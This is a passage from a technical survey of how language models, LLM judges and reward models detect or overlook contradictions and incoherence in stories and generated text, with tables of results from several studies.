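| Replace a noun | "which illustrator the author had hired" / "which readers the author had hired" | clear effect | medium effect |

The smallest GPT-2 behaves like a human reader when nouns are swapped or replaced, but not when verb endings are changed. Swapping the nouns and changing the verb ending both alter who does what to whom. People's early response is weak in both cases, while the models respond very differently to the two. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models rely on particular words and endings where people use a more general representation of roles. The comparison is imperfect because changing the ending also changes the word whose surprisal they measured.

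A model can also resemble people without representing coherence well. In the experiment with the menu, the smallest German model came closest to the human N400 because John's having left the restaurant barely affected its predictions. The largest model fitted the N400 less closely, but its probabilities better indicated whether the story made sense.

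## How models register contradictions within a story

A story can contradict itself even when each sentence makes sense on its own, as in the example of the burned shop. To register the contradiction, a model has to connect Ana unlocking the door with the earlier fire and infer that they can't both have happened.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. If $F$ is the set of everything the story establishes, then the statement $\phi$ is an error when

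$$F \setminus \{\phi\} \Rightarrow \neg\phi$$

To find a contradiction in a story, readers usually have to add beliefs the story doesn't state, such as that a shop that has burned to the ground no longer has a door. The search is also large, because even 50 sentences form 1,225 pairs. Checking every pair isn't enough, since two sentences may seem to conflict until a third explains them. When Ahuja and colleagues applied a model trained to detect contradictions between two sentences, it was barely better than guessing at identifying which stories had errors (53 percent). *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that people also often miss contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart.

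Stories have a clear advantage over single sentences because experimenters can change an earlier passage without changing the critical sentence.

### Shuffled texts and intruder sentences

The earliest tests of coherence were much cruder. The standard one shuffled the sentences of a news article and asked a model to tell the result from the original. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, trained several models on this task and then gave them other tests, in which they again had to pick the more coherent of two texts (guessing scores 50 percent):

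| Model | Shuffled news | Intruder sentence in Wikipedia | Right or wrong story ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unified Coherence model (2019) | 94% | 56% | 49% |
| XLNet, with only a final scoring layer trained | 72% | 53% | 52% |
| XLNet, fully trained | 98% | 71% | 72% |

The Unified Coherence model had evidently learned little beyond recognising shuffled news. XLNet transferred better, but only when training updated all its weights.

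Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) created the intruder test in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* by replacing one sentence of a short text with a sentence from a similar text. In a biography of an Irish handball player, for example, the intruder is the second sentence, which begins "It is a twelve time Asian Champion". The best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, correctly judged whether a Wikipedia text had an intruder 81.7 percent of the time after training on Wikipedia, but only 66.6 percent of the time after training on CNN articles. Always answering "no intruder" would have scored 57.3 percent.

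People scored 66.6 percent, so the model trained on Wikipedia seems to have beaten them, but much of its lead came from factual knowledge. Among texts on which all the human judges agreed, Shen and colleagues found that 97 percent of the intruders detected only by ALBERT required fact-checking. Most intruders also don't produce a contradiction. In a sample of 100 altered texts, 58 had a break in the flow of information and only 26 were logically inconsistent, like the painter born in 1954 who started art school in 1947.

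When Shen and colleagues froze ALBERT and trained only a classifier on top of it, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. They conclude that the model can't recognise incoherence without further training. But about 88 percent of the sentences were not intruders, so the classifier may have learned to label every sentence as normal. That would hide any weaker signal in the hidden states.

Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, did without a classifier and compared surprisal directly. They used the smallest GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. The results were mixed:

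- GPT-2 gave shuffled five-sentence stories a higher average surprisal than the originals 86 percent of the time. When only the first four sentences were shuffled, the fifth became more surprising just 50 percent of the time.
- GPT-2 gave the wrong ending of a story a higher surprisal than the right one 61 percent of the time.
- DialoGPT gave "i am a kindergarten teacher" a higher surprisal when the same speaker, rather than someone else, had just claimed to be a nurse. This held for 59 percent of such pairs.

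Some of these failures come from flawed test items. Beyer and colleagues found that the last sentence of a story sometimes still follows from the shuffled version. Their examples of contradictions also include a speaker who wants to be a famous artist and works as a kindergarten teacher, though both can be true.

### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used much better materials. Psychologists had written 18 pairs of stories to study how people notice contradictions, and the team added seven more with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The two stories in a pair have the same introduction, the same critical sentence and the same conclusion. They differ only in a passage before the critical sentence. In one story, that passage establishes that Mary is a vegetarian, and she later orders a cheeseburger.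 In the other, it describes her in a way that fits the order.

Three people sorted the contradictions into two kinds, with strong agreement. Fifteen stories contradict a character trait, as Mary's does. The other ten break an expectation about the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant.

The team tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families, including two reasoning models. In all six, the critical sentence had a higher average perplexity when it contradicted the story. The team then trained linear probes to classify each story as coherent or incoherent from a single hidden state, taken at the last token of either the critical sentence or the story. They kept both versions of each story in the same data split, so no probe was trained on one version and tested on the other.

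Finally, each model rated the stories for coherence from 1 to 7. The team used 30 variants of the prompt to reduce the influence of any one wording. The differences below are calculated from the paper's printed averages, because its column of differences doesn't match them (for example, it lists 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B).

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
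| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 |

Every model gave the incoherent stories an average rating of at least 4, the midpoint of the scale. Qwen2.5 7B barely distinguished the two kinds of story. Ratings of quality differed even less, by 0.39 points at most. Asking for a True or False answer about coherence did not help.

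One of the three basic wordings may have made the coherence ratings worse. Its instruction was to "rate the quality of the story", but its scale ran from poor to high coherence. A model that followed the instruction rather than the scale would have been less likely to give the story a lower rating for the contradiction.

de Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't remove the problem, and they give an example of it going wrong. Qwen3 8B treated a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as a possible inconsistency. Still, Qwen3 8B separated the stories better than any model except Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times its size. It is also newer than the others, so its advantage may have nothing to do with reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama 8B allows a closer comparison, and its ratings were no better than those of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

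### A signal at the contradiction and at the end

The next table gives the accuracy of each method at separating coherent from incoherent stories.

| Model | Perplexity of the critical sentence | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the story's end | The model's answers about coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
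| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Probes at the critical sentence were at least 80 percent accurate in every model. By the end of the story, accuracy had dropped to between 60 and 68 percent in the smaller models and to about 82 percent in the two large ones.

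With only 50 stories, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, and 60 percent is not reliably better than guessing. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe trained on about 45 stories could fit almost any set of labels perfectly. Testing on other stories keeps that fit from inflating the accuracy. However, the team trained probes at every layer, and choosing the best of several dozen layers somewhat overstates its accuracy. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, as Li and Kim did for grammar, would measure the size of this effect.

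The probe might also be responding to the earlier passage rather than the contradiction. A strict vegetarian and a formal restaurant both involve a rule that somebody could break. If most of the inconsistent versions set up a rule and most of the consistent ones don't, a probe could succeed by detecting the rule. Testing it just before the critical sentence would settle this, because the story doesn't yet contain a contradiction at that point.

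A third possibility, which de Langis and colleagues raise themselves, is that the probe detects surprise. This is hard to dismiss because perplexity did about as well as the probe in R1-Distill-Llama 8B and slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe led by 6 to 13 points in the other four models, but that amounts to only a few stories. The study therefore doesn't show that the hidden states carry information about coherence beyond what string probability provides.

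Surprise and incoherence are clearly different in good writing. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study by Ilinykh and colleagues that compared stories written by people and by five models about the same film images. The human stories scored higher on a combined measure of coherence (0.50, against 0.32 to 0.45 for the models) but were also much less predictable. Their average perplexity, measured with Qwen3-VL, was 13.6, against 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories. The coherence measure covered features such as how consistently characters reappear, not contradictions, but the results still show that a detector of surprise could penalise the better story.

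A third version of the story could separate surprise from incoherence. Mary might be a vegetarian who orders the cheeseburger for her nephew. The order would still be somewhat surprising after a passage about vegetarianism, but the story would make sense. Psychologists have found that explanations like this reduce the effect of an apparent contradiction on people without removing it completely. A coherence probe should group the explained version with the coherent stories.

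A probe can also make the opposite error and classify an incoherent story as coherent because its words match. In the Dutch experiments by Takmaz and colleagues, the hidden states for coherence illusions were closer to those for truly coherent stories than to those for plainly incoherent ones.

### Why the signal fades

The drop by the end of the story could mean that the models lose track of the contradiction, which de Langis and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the poor ratings. They point out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best ratings and one of the two best probes at the story's end. The other models don't fit the pattern well. Qwen2.5 72B had an equally good probe at the end but a rating difference of only 0.68, while Qwen3 8B had one of the worst probes at the end and the second-largest rating difference.

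The team also offers a less pessimistic explanation. In a story about Mary, the fact that her order was odd may not be useful at the last token, but attention could still retrieve that information from the token where the critical sentence ended.

Probing after the question would test for lasting information better than probing after the story. A question about the story's coherence makes earlier information relevant to the answer, so the hidden state just before the answer should contain whatever the model has retrieved from the story. An experimenter could also block attention from the question to the critical sentence. If the coherence ratings of incoherent stories then rose, the model must have been using information stored at that sentence.

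### Broken traits and broken settings

The models seem to register contradictions of a character's trait, such as Mary's cheeseburger, less strongly than contradictions of a setting, such as Tim's jeans. Probes were generally more accurate on broken settings, and perplexity rose more for them. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on world knowledge about places such as restaurants, and do less well when the relevant fact is true only within the story.

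The perplexity result is weaker than it looks, because the sentences about settings were less predictable to begin with. The following averages come from the 18 original pairs:

| Model | Trait: coherent → incoherent | Increase | Setting: coherent → incoherent | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 | ×1.74 | 22.1 → 35.8 | ×1.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 | ×1.86 | 16.0 → 31.3 | ×1.96 |
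| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 → 9.3 | ×1.49 | 16.4 → 25.1 | ×1.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 | ×2.18 | 14.5 → 27.6 | ×1.90 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rises by about 5 when a story contradicts a character trait and about 15 when it contradicts the setting, but it nearly doubles both times. The ratio is the fairer comparison because perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal. By ratio, two of these four models respond more strongly to contradicted traits. The two reasoning models respond more strongly to contradicted settings, whether measured by ratio or by absolute increase. These are ratios of averages, so comparing story by story could give a different result, but they don't support a general weakness with character traits.

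The remaining evidence comes from the probes, which had only 15 pairs of stories about traits and 10 about settings. The human comparison doesn't settle much either. People took about as long to read the critical sentence in stories about traits (1,914 milliseconds) as in stories about settings (1,968 milliseconds). The relevant measure is how much a contradiction slows them down, but the team had too little data to compare that between the two kinds of story.

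### Do the models know but not say?

The comparison between the probe and the models' ratings is uneven. The experimenters trained the probe on labelled examples and applied it to the exact sentence where the contradiction occurs. To rate a story accurately, a model has to find the contradiction without either kind of help. This weakens the natural reading of the results, that the models recognise the contradictions but don't report them.

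The probe at the end of the story has no such pointer, though it still has the labelled examples. The models' answers compare better with this probe. They were more accurate than the probe in Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, and between 5 and 11 points less accurate in the other four models. The paper describes only the large models' coherence ratings as better than chance, but its table lists accuracies of 72.0 and 73.7 percent for the answers of these two small models.

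A model can also have the right information in its output and still give the wrong answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

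They then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is positive. Suppose valid conclusions have margins around 6 and invalid ones around 3. The margins would separate the two, but the model would answer YES to both. This is close to what happened. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.89, so most of what the probe found was already present in the output. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

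Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers carry no information:

| Problem | Probe | Margin | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly placed threshold | succeeds | succeeds | adjust the threshold or show examples |
| Information missing from the output | succeeds | fails | read the hidden states |
| No readable information | fails | fails | none of these |

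Only in the second problem does the model register the contradiction but fail to report it. For the stories, the equivalent margin would be the model's score for True minus its score for False, compared within each pair. If Mary's order lowers that margin but the model still answers True, the problem is the threshold. Ratings that cluster around 6 out of 7 would fit this explanation, because they leave little room for differences. De Langis and colleagues did not report the margins, so we can't tell from their results which of the two problems occurred.

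*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also found that hidden states add little to a detector that already makes full use of the output. Adding them to signals from the output raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.002 in a Qwen model and 0.004 in a Llama model on one task, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. Neither study used stories, where the relevant evidence may be thousands of words away from the answer, but both show why a probe needs to be compared with the whole output, not just the answer.

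### Plot holes in longer stories

The models that de Langis and colleagues tested were small or middling even in 2025. Ahuja and colleagues tested stronger ones on a harder task, which was to decide whether a story of several hundred words contains a plot hole. They created the plot holes in four steps:

1. A language model divides a human-written story into three acts and lists facts from the first, such as a character's nationality.
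2. It rewrites the story as though one of those facts were false.
3. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. People read the result and confirm that it contradicts itself.

Half of the stories in the test had a plot hole, and the other half were unaltered originals.

| | Short stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
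| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| People | 76% | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well on the short stories as the nine English students who provided the human score, but almost every model performed close to chance on the longer ones. More reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66 to 73 percent and that of o3-mini from 55 to 63 percent, but slightly lowered o1's.

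People mostly erred by overlooking details, while the models often reported plot holes that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or a fairy tale contained magic. One model objected when a character who would not try any suit "more than once" tried several suits. Better detection therefore requires judgment about what counts as a contradiction, as well as a good memory for the story.

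These false alarms also affect claims about how often models write plot holes. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call to check its findings, and flagged plot holes in 31 percent of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45 percent of the models' summaries of them. Some of the new errors are real. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. A summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep. But the 31 percent for the originals is probably mostly false alarms, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone.

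### Newer models and book-length texts

By September 2026, story length was much less of an obstacle for at least one strong model. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, up to about 101,000 words apart. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to look for one category of error at a time, such as timeline or characterisation, and to quote the conflicting passages. It reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category. A weaker model had found 93 percent in the shorter stories but only 53 percent in the longer ones.

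Wan and Chen caution that the inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so they were easier to find than a plot hole that results from rewriting a whole story. The model also gave many false alarms. In the 24 cases where the two inserted statements were consistent, it reported a contradiction of the relevant kind 6 times. It reported some kind of error in 79 percent of the 24 cases, usually a change of style that the inserted text had caused.

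Finding one planted contradiction is also different from finding all the natural ones. In stories by an earlier version of Wan and Chen's writing system, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000. They think this is because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. They now ask it to report only those that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking that passage against everything before it.

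Natural contradictions may be common in the later parts of a story, which short tests leave out. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), groups of AI agents developed stories over 20 steps. In the group of frontier models, 56.1 percent of the contradictions appeared after the tenth step, compared with 36.9 percent in a group of Qwen models. Conflicts about time were the most common kind in both groups.

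Some contradictions can't be traced to a pair of conflicting sentences. The task in *PRELUDE* (2025) is to judge whether an invented backstory for a character fits the original novel. In one kind of conflict, called global, the backstory makes part of the plot or a character's motives unreasonable, though it may not contradict any single detail. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) describes a test for stories in which a character acts on information they could not have. Success at detecting conspicuous planted statements is weak evidence that a model can detect either kind of contradiction.

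The weak ratings may therefore be due partly to the model and partly to the question. When asked to search for contradictions and quote them, a strong 2026 model finds the obvious ones, even across a whole novel. No study seems to have repeated the test by de Langis and colleagues on a model that strong, so it is still unclear whether such a model would rate the story as less coherent overall when Mary orders the cheeseburger.

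## How judges and reward models score fluent but incoherent text

De Langis and colleagues used language models as LLM judges by asking them to rate contradictory stories. Developers use such ratings to compare systems and choose training data, so a judge that overrates fluent text can pass its error on to other models. A reward model can also overrate fluent text, in its case because it has no written definition of coherence to follow.

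### How a judge turns a rubric into a score

A judge gets its criteria from the prompt. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B to rate passages from 0 to 10 for "logical consistency, discourse flow, and overall quality", and to ignore their topic and genre. The model had to write the score before a one-sentence reason, so that the reason could not influence the score.

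They also used G-Eval, a method from 2023 that replaces the written number with an average. If $p(k)$ is the probability the judge gives to the rating $k$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5. Its score, the probability-weighted average, is 4.2. If a contradiction in the text changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the score drops to 3.8, although the most likely rating is 4 both times.

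Some rubrics mix coherence with fluency. The prompt in *Model vs. User* (2026) uses a single score from 1 to 100 to cover internal consistency, grammar, natural wording and vocabulary. A polished but contradictory answer could get the same score as a clumsy but consistent one, even if the judge followed the prompt. Even the "coherence-only" prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes grammatical readability. Definitions of fluency also vary. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared three papers that used judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. Only one used the definition that the benchmark's human raters had received, and another gave the judge no definition.

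### What preference pairs leave undecided

Training adjusts a reward model's scores $r_A$ for the preferred response and $r_B$ for the rejected one to minimise the average of

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}\right)$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when A is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when A is behind by 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, and nothing in it records why the person preferred A.

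This causes trouble when the better answers are also the better written ones. Imagine a reward model that considers only two properties:

$$r = a\,c + b\,f$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a coherent text and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 for a fluent text and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. Suppose that in every training pair, A resembles "Maya baked a cake in the oven" and B resembles "Maya have bake cake inside sigh". The difference in score is always $a + b$, so the loss can't distinguish between these three models:

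| Weights | Training loss | "Maya have bake cake in oven" | "Maya baked a cake inside a sigh" | Probability of preferring the oven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a=4$, $b=0$ | 0.018 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| $a=2$, $b=2$ | 0.018 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| $a=0$, $b=4$ | 0.018 | 0 | 4 | 2% |

More pairs of the same kind would not help. A penalty on large weights would favour the middle row, where coherent but clumsy text and fluent nonsense get the same score. It helps to add a pair in which the preferred answer is coherent but clumsy and the other is fluent nonsense. The difference is then $a - b$, and the loss falls as weight moves from fluency to coherence.

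Real preference data are less extreme, but surface features still predict many of the labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on surface form alone. These reproduced between 55 and 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones, and argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. None of this work isolates coherence from fluency, so nobody seems to know how strong that confound is.

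Correcting data for length bias can also create the opposite bias. In RewardBench, a test for reward models, preferred responses had to be no longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response was then the right answer in 59.7 percent of pairs, so a reward model can score better than chance by favoring shorter responses.

A better design varies the two properties independently. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives each question a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per question. In the three hardest pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that relies on style will score it higher. A version for coherence would use consistent and contradictory answers and vary the quality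 of the prose instead of the length and formatting.

### The 2024 test of whether judges confuse criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* that GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency were generally more correlated with one another than human experts' scores were. To test whether the model was confusing the criteria, they damaged one property of a text at a time.

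They used GPT-4 to damage 1,000 texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) in 18 ways each. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect. The judges then scored every version on 11 criteria. The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for some kinds of damage, with examples from a summary about a man who wants a tablet.

| Damage | Example | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality |
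| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong connectives | However, Josh will call Brian | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Reordered sentences | The call comes before the reason for it | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Wrong verb forms | Josh want to buying a tablet | 2.43 | 0.98 | 2.97 |
| Spelling mistakes | Josh wantts to buy a tablet | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 |
| Conflict with the source | Apple is the best brand | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 |

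Wrong verb forms lowered the coherence score at least six times as much as either kind of damage to coherence did. The judge may have been scoring grammar when asked about coherence, but the comparison is uneven because the bad grammar affects every sentence, while a three-sentence summary is still easy to follow with its sentences in the wrong order.

In the last row, by contrast, GPT-3.5 took 2.80 points off the fluency score of a summary that contradicts its source, even though such a summary can be perfectly fluent. The judge was therefore responding to more than good prose, and it seems to have lowered every score for any conspicuous fault, whichever criterion the prompt named.

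GPT-4 detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5 did, but it was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained as a judge, did worst on both counts. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion or to check their own evaluations brought slight, unstable improvements. Reasoning did improve overall accuracy. When GPT-3.5 analysed a summary before rating it, the correlation between its coherence scores and human ones rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

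These judges are now several generations old, but some of the confusion remains. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay scoring, where a general impression influences the scores for separate traits. LLM judges' scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.264 after correction for the essays' real quality. The figure for the most halo-prone group of human raters was about the same, 0.26, but according to the paper, such numbers depend heavily on the calibration method.

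### Damaging coherence but not fluency

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a harder test of coherence on 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. They had a language model insert contradictions, reverse causes and effects, or break the transitions between sentences, and they used a program to shuffle sentences or words. As a control, the language model also paraphrased the passages without changing their claims.

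The table shows how far each change moved the average score from the average for human texts. The unit is the normal variation between two samples of human text. UniEval, an evaluator from 2022, scores fluency and coherence separately.

| Change | Direct judge | G-Eval | UniEval coherence | UniEval fluency | GPT-2 perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
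| Reversed causes | 9.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Contradictions | 16.2 | 9.9 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Broken transitions | 26.0 | 33.9 | 4.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 28.1 | 41.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Shuffled words | 40.0 | 49.2 | 41.1 | 99.4 | 46.9 |

The contradictions are the most useful case because they affected perplexity and the fluency score no more than harmless paraphrasing did, so the damaged passages must have read about as smoothly as the controls. UniEval's coherence score barely changed either. The two judges based on Qwen3.5-27B still responded clearly, which is good evidence that a modern judge can detect incoherence even when the prose is fluent.

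These numbers are not points on the rating scale, but in another part of the study, one unit corresponds to just under 0.1 points on the direct judge's scale. If the same is true here, contradictions moved the average rating by about 1.6 points out of 10, and shuffled words moved it by almost 4. The figures are also averages over hundreds of passages with the most severe damage, so they don't show how often the judge would rate a particular passage below its original, which is what matters when a judge has to choose between two responses.

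### Damaging the surface but not the content

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran the reverse test on a system that scores students' short answers about situations at work and in study groups. GPT-5 models check each answer for features such as signs of collaboration, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and rescored them. Cohen's $d$ expresses the change in score relative to the spread of the scores.

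| Change | Average score | $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.11 | |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Matched with another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

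Altering 30 percent of the characters hardly changed the average score, although it makes a phrase like "our scoring system is robust" almost unreadable to a person. Scores fell far more for fluent answers to the wrong question. The average score dropped steeply when 40 percent of the characters were altered, probably because the models could no longer recover the content.

Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they designed the system to ignore writing quality, so other judges may not do as well. An answer to the wrong question is also irrelevant rather than incoherent. Still, the study shows that a scorer built on language models need not reward polish, although one stock phrase about being respectful and non-confrontational raised the average score by 0.17.

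A judge can pass a test like this and still miss changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Three people first confirmed which edits to the text should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, such as changes in formatting or tone, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. Removing a hedge like "may" changed the verdict 21 percent of the time, and strengthening a quantifier did so 44.5 percent of the time.

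Overclaiming is subtler than a contradiction, so the 31.9 percent figure should not be applied to coherence, but the logic still holds. A judge that gave every text the same score would be unaffected by bad spelling but would never detect a contradiction. The same judge therefore has to be tested on both spelling and contradictions, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Walsh and Ivan did.

### Whether better judges solve the problem

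The contrast between UniEval and Qwen3.5-27B suggests that stronger models handle contradictions much better. Among current models, size and reasoning help less reliably. All seven of Chen and colleagues' judges, some with reasoning and some without, responded less when a claim became more certain ("may improve" becoming "improves") than when its scope became broader. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much rewording the prompt changed 25 judges' scores. Coherence was the most affected of four tasks, and larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable. Reducing the coherence score to a yes-or-no label removed 58.6 percent of the effect, so much of the instability comes from choosing between neighbouring ratings.

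Coherence scores also transfer poorly between languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) used a judge to rank six models by the dialogues they wrote in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The rankings for grammar and fluency were similar across languages, with rank correlations of at least 0.62. For coherence, the correlation was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The models' real coherence could differ between languages, but correlations this low look more like a problem with the judge.

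However, fluency is not always easier to judge than coherence. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed moderately with experts on the coherence of summaries, but their agreement on fluency was worse than chance. The rubric may partly explain this, since it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

### Familiar wording and polish

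A judge might also prefer text simply because it can easily predict the wording. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which judges tended to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity. That could explain why judges favour their own writing, which is easy for them to predict.

More recent measurements suggest a modest effect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of between −0.3 and −0.4 between the preferences of one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, and the difference in perplexity between two answers, so perplexity accounts for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

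Perplexity does not fully explain why judges favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On the paper's measure, where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a medical one.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that are unusually probable under a particular language model, which would indicate a preference for that model's style. This effect accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and between 4 and 16 percent for individual models.

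These are correlations, and predictable text may sometimes deserve its higher score. They also don't show that predictability outweighs content, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. Text from GPT-2-medium had a lower perplexity than human text (10.1 against 18.9), but their judge gave it a lower average rating (1.67 against 3.96). The perplexities were computed with GPT-2-large, so the human text may have been more predictable to the judge than these figures imply.

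The evidence on polish is similarly mixed, and a judge or reward model that prefers it in one setting may well ignore it in another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, warns that judges may overvalue fluent but weak reasoning, but gives no effect size. However, Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found a negligible bias towards longer answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing on its benchmark, which tests whether answers suit a particular user.

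### Gibberish is a different failure

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading reward models can score some gibberish above good answers, although ordinary random text scored far below them. This doesn't prove that reward models can't tell sense from nonsense, because gibberish is neither coherent nor fluent, so a reward model that scored only fluency should give it a low score.

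The more likely explanation is that the input was unfamiliar. Preference pairs consist almost entirely of readable text, and the loss does little to control the scores of strings unlike anything in those pairs. Some of these strings can get high scores even if the model ranks readable answers well.

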